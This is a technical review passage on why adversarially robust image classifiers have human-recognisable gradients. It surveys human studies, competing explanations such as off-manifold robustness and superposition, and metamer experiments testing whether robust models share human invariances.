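In most of this early work, the researchers judged the pictures by eye. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) noted that claims about the human alignment of robust models rested mostly on visualisations. They knew of no formal validation and called for extensive experiments with human subjects.

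*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) scored gradient maps by how accurately a classifier could label them, rather than judging them by eye. But a classifier may correctly label a map that means nothing to a person, so the score measures how much information the map contains about the category, not how closely it resembles what people see.

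Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with those of a generative model. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, and from it one can calculate the *score*, which is the direction in which a small change makes an image more probable:

score at x = (denoised version of x − x) / σ²

Here σ is the noise level. The researchers then used Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) to measure how similar a classifier's gradient was to the score. LPIPS feeds two pictures to a trained network, here AlexNet, and compares the resulting activations. It matches people's judgements of similarity between photographs much better than pixel distances do.

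This gives a repeatable number, but it uses a diffusion model in place of an ideal classifier, which nobody has, and LPIPS in place of a human observer. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, describe the data behind LPIPS as small patches of real images with various distortions. Gradient maps look quite different from these patches, so LPIPS's agreement with people may not carry over to them.

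Studies with people have since supplied part of what Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked for. In the largest, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on nine networks. Participants saw photographs, or synthetic images made by feature visualisation, that strongly or weakly activate one unit inside a network. They then picked which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

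When shown synthetic images, people did significantly better on a robust ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one, so robust training made these images more informative to them. The robust network also beat every other network except GoogLeNet, an ordinary network almost a decade old. Earlier researchers had tuned the visualisation method mainly on GoogLeNet, which may explain why it did so well. Photographs helped people far more than synthetic images did, even for the robust network, and gave scores of about 80% across the networks.

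*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) also reports studies in which people interpreted the features of a robust ResNet-50. For each feature, they saw generated images alongside heatmaps and the six photographs that activated the feature most, so the result is weak evidence about the generated images alone.

The evidence from people is thinner for gradient maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training concentrates the map on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10 the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels matter equally and approaches 1 when very few matter, rose from 0.49 to 0.68. But the maps also became less stable in that they could change even when the network's scores hardly did. Blurring the activations of an early layer during adversarial training reduced this problem. In a study with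 65 participants, people rated the maps from networks trained this way as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings show which maps people prefer, but not whether people could identify the object from the map or whether the map is right about the network.

### Where the effect weakens

Srinivas and colleagues compared three training methods on CIFAR-10, varying the strength of the robustness training in each. The gradients' similarity to the diffusion model's score rose with strength, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. With weak robustness training, networks were accurate but their gradients looked like noise. With very strong training, networks stopped responding even to changes that matter, and both their accuracy and the similarity dropped. Very strong adversarial training caused the same decline on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, so making a network more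 robust does not always make its gradients more readable.

Gradients show some structure when models are trained with small budgets. *MAGIC* (2022), which synthesizes images using a "quasi-robust" classifier trained with a low budget so that it stays accurate, reports that gradients become more structured as the budget grows. But the gain can be slight. When Bhusal and colleagues trained on ImageNette, a set of ImageNet photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the Gini index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53.

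The training task and the norm also affect the generated images. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier only to tell horses from zebras, the ℓ∞-robust version relied on backgrounds, and using it to translate between the two animals failed to give meaningful results. The ℓ2-robust version did change the animals. They attribute the ℓ∞ failure to the task being too easy, since a network that never has to learn stripes can't add them to a picture.

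Network design also affects how these images look. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations of a robust vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and processes them together. The reconstructions showed the features of the originals but often had a grid of squares. Reconstructions from robust convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, were cleaner.

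### Models that connect images and text

The model CLIP maps images and captions to lists of numbers that are similar when the image and caption match. It can therefore judge whether an image fits any phrase, rather than only a fixed set of categories. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, trained CLIP adversarially and found that its gradients became recognisable. They could then generate an image for a caption by changing pixels directly, with no separate image generator. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) treats this approach as a starting point that does not yet produce realistic pictures.

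Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues made CLIP robust without using category labels. Their method, called FARE, starts from an existing model and looks for the permitted change that moves an image's embedding furthest from its original value. It then adjusts the weights to keep the two close:

minimise over the new weights: the average over x of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of ‖ original embedding of x − new embedding of x + δ ‖² ]

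They began with a noisy grey image and changed it so that its embedding matched that of a photograph. Ordinary CLIP gave uninterpretable noise. The robust version recovered the subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small text, although one of the models compresses each image to only 640 numbers. Changing the starting image mainly shifted the result slightly or mirrored it. Matching a caption's embedding instead produced less realistic pictures, but they included recognisable famous people and paintings that CLIP had memorised. Since FARE uses no labels, recognisable inversions do not depend on training the network to classify.

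The same paper compares the embeddings with human judgements. People see a reference picture and two others and choose which is more similar to the reference, while the model chooses the one with the closer embedding. On NIGHTS, a set of such choices, one CLIP model agreed with people 85.1% of the time before robust training and 91.1% after it. DINO, another type of image model, improved only from 90.2% to 90.9%. These figures support the claim that robust training can bring embeddings closer to human judgements of whole-image similarity, but they do not measure how recognisable the gradients are.

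### Robust gradients as a tool

Image generators also use these gradients. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it in many small steps, and a classifier can steer the process if each step also follows its gradient for the desired category. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced the usual classifier with an adversarially trained one that works on noisy images, and obtained better pictures. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still uses the technique. The paper's reasons are that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy, so they may steer generation poorly, and that robust gradients tend to add features that people associate with the category.

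Robust models can also help produce counterfactual images, which are altered pictures that show what would have to be different for a classifier to give another answer. Finding one means searching for a picture close to the original that gets the new label. Attackers find adversarial examples the same way, so for an ordinary classifier the search usually just adds noise that people can't see. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, instead measured closeness by the activations of a robust network, while still explaining an ordinary one.

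Their method works as follows.

1. Use an image generator to represent both the original picture and a real example of the target category.
2. Find a sequence of generated pictures between them along which the robust network's activations change as little as possible.
3. Pull the end of the sequence back towards the original, keeping only pictures to which the ordinary classifier still gives the target label.

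On three image datasets, this method avoided the noise-like or implausible changes that earlier methods produced. However, its images depend on a generator that makes them realistic and a robust network that favours visible changes, as well as on the ordinary classifier. A convincing counterfactual therefore does not show that the ordinary classifier relies on the features that changed.

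## Why would robust training make gradients recognisable?

Adversarial training trains a network to keep its answer when an image changes slightly. Its objective does not refer to edges, ears or stripes, yet the trained network's gradients follow them. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, based on the invariances that people and robust networks share, the norm that limits the attacker, the difference between natural images and all other arrays of pixels, and the way networks pack features into their layers. Few experiments test these explanations against the gradients themselves.

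### Shared invariance

Tsipras and colleagues argued that people ignore the changes in Δ, so a network that learns to ignore them too moves closer to people. The effect on the gradient follows from a short calculation. When an image changes by a tiny amount δ, a score moves by roughly the sum, over all colour values, of the gradient times δ. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can therefore move the score by about

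ε × (length of the gradient)

Training against this attacker penalises sensitivity. If thousands of barely relevant pixels each have a small effect on the score, the attacker can change them all at once, and the worst-case loss rises.

Invariance explains why the noise disappears from the gradient but not why a picture of the object remains. A network that gave every image the same scores would be perfectly invariant, and its gradient would be zero everywhere. The recognisable part must therefore come from training the network to predict the correct labels. Shared invariance also doesn't determine which visible features remain, since a network could ignore noise and still classify horses by their pastures.

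Randomised smoothing and gradient penalties also make a network insensitive to small changes and produce recognisable gradients. That fits the idea, but it fits the other explanations equally well.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues studied a problem simple enough for exact analysis. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how much the data vary in each direction. Ordinary training estimates μ and Σ from the data, and the classifier answers with the sign of

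x · Σ⁻¹μ

Its gradient is therefore Σ⁻¹μ for every input. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance, so a direction in which the data vary little gets a large weight, even if the two classes lie close together along it.

In the robust version, an attacker moves each point by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε before the loss is calculated. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small budgets, training still finds the true mean but replaces the covariance with

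Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here I is the identity matrix, which has the same variance in every direction, and λ falls as the budget grows. With a tiny budget, λ is huge and Σᵣ is almost equal to Σ. With a larger budget, the I term matters more, and the classifier treats the data as if they varied more than they do. The relative change is greatest in the directions where the data vary least.

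Suppose the means are ±(1, 0.1) and the variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 0.01. Each coordinate's mean is one standard deviation from zero, so each coordinate alone predicts the label with 84% accuracy. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift the first coordinate's mean only from 1 to 0.8, but can shift the second's from 0.1 to −0.1, its mean in the other class, so the second coordinate is a useful but non-robust feature.

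Setting λ = 4 raises the first variance from 1 to 1.46 and the second from 0.01 to 0.31, about thirty times its true value. The table also includes the limit as λ approaches zero, where the gradient points exactly along the line joining the two means.

| | Ordinary | Robust, λ = 4 | Limit, λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of second coordinate relative to first | 10 | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| Angle between gradient and line joining the means | 79° | 20° | 0° |
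| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | 92.1% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of 0.2 | 49.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes with a large rotation of the gradient and a loss of seven percentage points in accuracy. Rotating the gradient the rest of the way lowers accuracy a little further and adds no robustness against this attack. The example is only illustrative, because the theorem determines the relationship between λ and ε only up to constants. The formula also solves a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which approaches the exact one as the number of dimensions grows.

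Two further theorems generalise the pattern. One compares worst cases over all possible positions of the means, and shows that the largest angle between the gradient and the line joining them is smaller for the robust classifier. The other shows that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker causes an ordinary classifier the least extra loss when the data vary equally in all directions. Vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier measures distance in standard deviations, so a step of 0.2 in the second coordinate is as large as a step of 2 in the first, while the attacker's limit counts steps of the same length equally in either coordinate. Robust training mixes the two measures, and Ilyas and colleagues conclude that it acts as a prior on the features that a classifier learns. This prior depends on the norm used to limit the attacker,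 so a different norm would give a different prior.

The model does not include human perception. It uses the line joining the means as a proxy for a meaningful direction, which assumes that people notice differences that are large in pixel distance. The classifier is also linear, so its gradient is the same for every input, whereas a robust network's gradient traces the particular object in each photograph. The model therefore shows how a norm can turn a gradient towards large differences between classes, but it does not explain why the gradients of robust networks follow the edges of objects.

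### Robustness away from natural images

Srinivas and colleagues try to explain recognisable gradients through the structure of natural images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and almost every possible combination of them looks like static. Natural pictures are thought to occupy a much smaller curved surface within the space of all combinations, called the data manifold. Some small changes to a photograph stay on this surface, such as slightly darkening an animal's coat or turning its head. All other small changes leave the surface and usually add something like noise.

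An input gradient g splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, g = g_on + g_off. Srinivas and colleagues define one quantity for the gradient and one for the model's behaviour:

- misalignment of the gradient = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²
- relative off-manifold sensitivity = the average squared change in the score when only the off-manifold part of random noise is added, divided by the average squared change when all of it is added

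They prove that the two are equal when the noise is very small. The score then changes by the gradient times the noise, and the average square of that change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is entirely off-manifold, only g_off contributes. A network's gradients therefore lie along the manifold exactly when the network is much less sensitive to changes off the manifold.

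Robust training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of direction, so it is not obvious why it should produce this property. Srinivas and colleagues explain it with the method that penalises large gradients. Because the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the objective separates:

loss + c‖g‖² = (loss + c‖g_on‖²) + c‖g_off‖²

Training images lie on the manifold, so fitting their labels requires the scores to change along it. Reducing g_on therefore conflicts with accuracy, but reducing g_off does not. As the penalty c grows, g_off should shrink first. The network should also lose sensitivity along the manifold, where cats and dogs differ, only when c becomes large. An intermediate penalty then gives the best alignment, because a weaker one leaves noise in the gradient and a stronger one removes part of the object.

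To test this on CIFAR-10, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers (here 128) and reconstructs it, and used it to estimate a 128-dimensional space of on-manifold directions at each image. They then added random changes of a fixed size, either along these directions or perpendicular to them (off-manifold), and measured how far the classifier's output moved. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern held for three robustness objectives and ten random seeds.

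The peak in similarity between the classifiers' gradients and a diffusion model's score fell in the middle of this range, where networks were insensitive to off-manifold changes and still accurate. The reason for choosing the score as a yardstick comes from the theory. In symbols, the score at an image x is ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the image's log probability. Now consider the best classifier anyone could build, which knows exactly how the images in each class are distributed. Its gradient is a combination of scores:

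∇ log p(y | x) = (score for class y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) × (score for class j)

Each score points along the manifold, so their combination does too. Any part of the image that has the same distribution in every class cancels out. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, for example, only the animal contributes to the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues call the part that remains the signal, and hypothesise that people find gradients meaningful exactly when they lie on the signal's manifold.

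They tested this on handwritten digits by placing the letter "A" above or below each digit. The letter was the same in every class, so it carried no information. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The result supports the hypothesis, though the task is far easier than finding an animal in a photograph.

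The derivation has gaps. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Their separation of signal and background also fails when backgrounds help to predict the label, as they often do in a dataset with many diverse categories. In that case even the best classifier's gradient would highlight the background. Zaher and colleagues nevertheless cite the explanation as a reason for using a robust network to measure distances between images.

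The data manifold is a property of images and differs from the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) relates the dimension of that set to robustness.

Some datasets have too few examples, or examples too unlike each other, to outline a usable manifold. For this case, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that the classifier with the lowest loss, under a limit on the size of its gradients and offsets, has a gradient at each training input that is a multiple of that input. This classifier is also as robust as possible to small changes around those inputs. A gradient might then look like a cat because it is a scaled copy of the cat photograph. But following such a gradient would only strengthen or weaken the existing picture,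 whereas the gradients of robust networks can add features of another category. Walker and colleagues also found that this alignment weakened on handwritten digits as they added altered copies of the training images, so it is unlikely to be the main reason gradients become recognisable on large photographic datasets.

### Features that share dimensions

The remaining explanation concerns how the network stores features internally. Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly changes the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

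Interference between features does little harm on natural images if few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and an attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading for "cat" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 although no cat feature has changed. The perturbation would look like noise because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

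Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each feature is rarer, so the researchers controlled superposition by varying how often features occurred, from every input to one in ten. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with an ℓ2 change equal to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features paired up in opposite directions.

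They also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks, whose features interfered with each other about twice as much on average.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-size classifier, because its true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features out of a large learned set. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its activations with a given number of features. Adversarial examples also activated more features than clean images did, an average of 351 against 126 in the last stage. Both findings are consistent with less interference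 in robust networks, but they are indirect, because the researchers could not change superposition in these networks to see whether robustness changed with it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what an attack should look like. Their artificial network compresses its inputs with a matrix Wₑ and then scores each class c with a vector w_c. The most effective ℓ2 attack that turns class j into class k is proportional to

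Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In this linear network, the expression is also the input gradient of the difference between the two scores. It has non-zero entries for every class whose direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, including classes unrelated to j or k. Interference would therefore add irrelevant patterns to the gradient as well as make the network vulnerable.

Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The experiment also suggests that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced the features into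 nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". When this layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. This fits the paper's conclusion that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause.

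Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that robustness training reduces superposition because the network drops its non-robust features and so has fewer to store. In the same small networks, Elimadi planted 30 strong features, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at the two highest levels. This result connects the superposition account to the work on non-robust features. However, the planted features differ only in strength, and an attack of a given size easily overwrites a weak one, so the design makes this outcome likely. The networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than predict labels.

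Evidence from trained classifiers is less consistent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of features in a layer from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread over its features. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number in networks trained to distinguish two classes, but cut it by up to 60% in networks trained on ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold.

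Bereska and colleagues point out that if robust networks were easier to interpret simply because they stored fewer features, robust training should always reduce the number of features. Gorton and Lewis measured reconstruction error on ImageNet networks, not the number of features, so both results can be right. But a low reconstruction error may not mean a simple network. Elimadi (2026) found in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* that robust training of the language model GPT-2 Small lowered the error without making the circuit behind a given behaviour uniformly smaller.

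### Training for aligned gradients directly

All four explanations start from robustness and try to reach recognisable gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran the experiment in the other direction. They trained networks on unaltered images only, and added a term that rewards the gradient for pointing the right way:

loss on the label + strength × the sum over classes t of [ 1 − cos(gradient of the score for t, target direction for t) ]

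Because the cosine ignores length, the term does not reward small gradients, which other researchers had already linked to robustness.

No one knows the correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the training image towards a representative of class t: an arbitrary image of that class, the average of all its images, or the one nearest to the training image. The fourth is an estimate of the gradient of log p(t | x), which by Bayes' rule is the score of images in class t minus the score of images in general. A diffusion model can estimate both scores.

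They confirmed by eye that following the trained networks' gradients added features of the chosen class. They then tested the networks with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack that can reveal when a network seems robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker. The table shows results for CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
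|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, gradients aligned to class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18, gradients aligned to diffusion scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (ℓ2) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (ℓ∞) | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, gradients aligned to diffusion scores | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
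| Vision transformer, adversarial (ℓ2) | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial (ℓ∞) | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

Networks trained with the alignment term gained considerable robustness without ever training on an attacked image. Strengthening the term made the generated pictures more recognisable and the networks more robust. Under an ℓ2 attack of 1.0, twice the usual budget, the aligned ResNet-18 had 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the network trained adversarially at 0.5. When Ganz and colleagues added the term to existing robust training methods, accuracy under the attack used in training rose by 0.9 and 2.2 percentage points.

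On the ResNet-18, adversarial training still did better against attacks at the budgets used in training, and the aligned networks lost more accuracy on unaltered images. The vision transformer results favour alignment, but the transformers were trained from scratch on a small dataset, where adversarial training works poorly. With the three simpler targets, the vision transformer reached only about 14% to 15% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack.

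The experiment shows that changing gradients can change robustness, so aligned gradients are not merely a by-product. It does not show that recognisability itself improves robustness. All four targets contain information about the class, and any of them might help by turning the gradient away from faint, easily reversed patterns. The Gaussian example predicts this, since pointing the gradient along the line between the two class means, with no attacker in training, raises accuracy under attack from 49.7% to 79.1%.

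### Which explanations compete

Shared invariance is compatible with all the other accounts, which can be read as attempts to explain how a network comes to ignore what people ignore. The Gaussian model and the off-manifold account are harder to reconcile. In the Gaussian example, the ordinary classifier is the most accurate one possible, yet its gradient is 79° from the line joining the means, and any turn towards that line reduces accuracy. On the off-manifold account, the best possible classifier already has meaningful gradients, and the first part of the improvement in gradients should not reduce accuracy.

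The two theories are formally compatible, because Gaussian data fill the whole space and so no direction in that model leads off the manifold. But they predict different things about what a network loses when its gradients become clearer. Srinivas and colleagues found that their best-aligned networks were still accurate, which favours their account. However, the fixed-target experiment described earlier showed that some invisible patterns predict the labels of new photographs, so removing them should reduce accuracy.

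These accounts may be compatible because of how Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold. Their autoencoder keeps 128 numbers per image, so it will mostly preserve large, visible variation and drop faint patterns, even those that predict the label. Some of the "off-manifold" sensitivity that robust training removes may therefore be sensitivity to useful, non-robust features. Testing this would require checking how well the discarded directions predict the label.

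Superposition conflicts with the non-robust features account only if it is taken to explain adversarial examples completely, as Gorton and Lewis's title presents it. Stevinson and colleagues treat the two as complementary, and argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with those of other features. They also expect attacks on superposed features to move images off the manifold, since natural images do not activate features in those combinations. Superposition may therefore be one reason ordinary networks are sensitive to off-manifold changes.

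The off-manifold account has the most direct support as an explanation of recognisable gradients, because Srinivas and colleagues measured the proposed cause and the similarity of the gradients in the same networks. The superposition experiments measured vulnerability, interference and reconstruction error, but not whether gradients become easier to recognise as interference falls.

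## Do people recognise images that a robust model treats as equivalent?

All four explanations concern the changes that a robust network responds to, but recognisable gradients do not show whether it ignores the same changes as people. Feather and colleagues' model metamers can test this. They are made by altering white noise until the network responds to it as it does to a photograph, so any difference that the network ignores can remain.

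If people ignored the same differences as the model, they would still see a dog in a metamer made from a photograph of a dog. The researchers therefore asked people to name the object rather than judge whether the two pictures looked identical. Requiring the pictures to look identical would be too strict, because a person can tell them apart using any part of the visual system, whereas most of these networks learned a single task. A model that fails the naming test would fail the stricter one too, because anyone who can't name a metamer can tell it from the photograph.

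Passing the test means much less than failing it, because a network that merely copied its input would pass perfectly. Only the original photograph would match itself. The early stages of real networks come close to this, and their metamers look so much like the originals that people name them easily. The informative results come from late stages, where the network has discarded more of the image.

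### Naming the metamers of ordinary networks

Feather and colleagues used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Online participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for 300 more, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one stage of one network. About 20 people took part in each experiment. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people named 88.8% of natural images correctly.

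The first experiments covered ten standard networks, five of them trained on larger datasets than the usual ImageNet set. People named metamers less accurately at each later network stage and were close to guessing at the last stages, while the networks classified their own metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. A metamer's activations usually correlated almost perfectly with the photograph's, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could name, so poor matching does not explain the result.

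The researchers also tested four self-supervised networks, which are trained without labels to give similar activations to different crops and alterations of the same image. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but at the final stages people again did little better than chance. The networks evidently acquire many invariances besides those they were trained for.

Ordinary networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Training on Stylized ImageNet, a set of pictures with altered textures, reduces this tendency, but it did not make the metamers of either design tested, ResNet-50 or the older AlexNet, any easier to recognise.

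### What adversarial training changes

Feather and colleagues first tested five adversarially trained networks. People recognised metamers from all five significantly more often than metamers from the ordinary network. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not give this benefit. The improvement was not certain in advance, because adversarial training directly targets only excessive sensitivity.

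This control used far less noise than Kaur and colleagues did when they obtained recognisable images from networks trained on random noise, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 3 moves each colour value in a 224 by 224 picture by about two levels out of 255. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, more than sixty times as much. Randomised smoothing also averages the network's scores over many noisy copies of the picture.

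Late-stage metamers were still not fully recognisable for any robust network. Choosing among 16 icons also inflates the scores, since people can often pick the right icon for a badly distorted picture. The researchers found a similar pattern in networks that recognise spoken words. For these networks, training on adversarial perturbations to the simulated output of the ear helped more than training on perturbations to the sound wave, so the benefit depends on where the perturbation is applied.

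Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, used an easier test. They started from noise and searched for an image that matched a target photograph's activations in the last layer before the scores, then asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. People chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary network. When people had to match each result to one of three similar photographs, they were right 97.1% of the time for the robust network, so its matched images keep a good deal of detail. But picking the right photograph from a few is easier than naming an object after a brief glimpse, so the two sets of figures are compatible.

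### Robustness does not predict recognisability

Resisting adversarial examples and having recognisable metamers are logically separate properties of a model. A model is robust around a photograph if it gives the photograph's label to every picture that people can't distinguish from it. The photograph's metamers are the pictures that the model represents in the same way, and they are recognisable if people also give them the photograph's label. A network that gave the output "cat" for every image would resist every adversarial change to a photograph of a cat, but pure noise would be one of that photograph's metamers.

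Across 26 visual models, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and people's accuracy on metamers from the final stage. Most of that correlation came from the gap between the adversarially trained models and the rest. They then tested 25 adversarially trained models from a public robustness ranking. These models varied widely on both measures, but the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With a sample this small, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but a model's place in a robustness ranking is a weak guide to how well people recognise its metamers.

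In a similar case, Nanda and colleagues trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 with the same ℓ2 budget of 1. The last column gives the share of matched images that survey participants judged closer to the target photograph than to the starting noise.

| Adversarially trained network | Accuracy under attack | Judged closer to the target |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 52.9% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.9% | 96.0% |
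| Inception-v3 | 51.0% | 82.0% |
| VGG16 | 48.4% | 38.8% |

The four networks are almost equally robust, but one network's matched images nearly always resemble the target, while another's usually resemble noise. For ordinary versions of the same designs, fewer than 10% of matched images resembled the target. Only three people completed each survey, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of participants.

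Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet whose design makes them more robust. LowpassAlexNet blurs the picture before shrinking it, which reduces aliasing, an error in which shrinking turns fine patterns into false coarse ones. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed edge filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. The two were equally robust, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's. The gain was large at intermediate stages and small at the final ones, so blurring apparently removes some invariances that people don't share, but not those that arise near the output.

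Robustness to unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not reliably predict recognisability either (the correlations were −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks, neither significant), nor did scores for predicting brain activity. Feather and colleagues conclude that something in the adversarial training procedure, rather than robustness itself, makes metamers more recognisable, but they do not identify what it is.

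### How much depends on the search?

Many images can match the same activations, and a search returns only some of them. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, a study of simpler models of human vision, warns that the method of generating the samples can strongly influence the outcome. Nanda and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether the late layers of ordinary networks resemble human vision. They write the search as minimising

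relative mismatch in activations + λ × R(x)

where R(x) is an optional extra term and λ sets its strength. With no extra term, the search depends only on the network and the starting point. A "human-leaning" term rewards smooth pictures, as many visualisation methods do. Their new "adversarial" term rewards pictures that look as different as possible from the target, according to the perceptual distance LPIPS.

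The table shows the share of results that were closer to the target than to the starting noise, as measured by LPIPS rather than by human judges.

| Network | No extra term | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, robust | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ordinary | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robust | 63% | 79% | 0% |
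| CIFAR-10 VGG16, robust | 0% | 41% | 1% |

The adversarial term changed the results more than the human-leaning term did. It made nearly every network, including the robust ones, seem unlike human vision. The human-leaning term raised the ordinary networks to between 0% and 27%, so they still did not seem human-like. It also failed to reconstruct noise targets, because it removes fine detail whether or not the network uses it.

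The near-zero scores in the last column should be read with caution, because LPIPS was used both to guide the search and to score the images, and people never saw them. LPIPS also gave lower scores than people did in the surveys, favouring the target for 54% of the robust ResNet-50's images, compared with 99.5% for people. However, it ranked the networks in much the same order as people did, and Nanda and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. They also recommend leaving out the extra term when comparing models.

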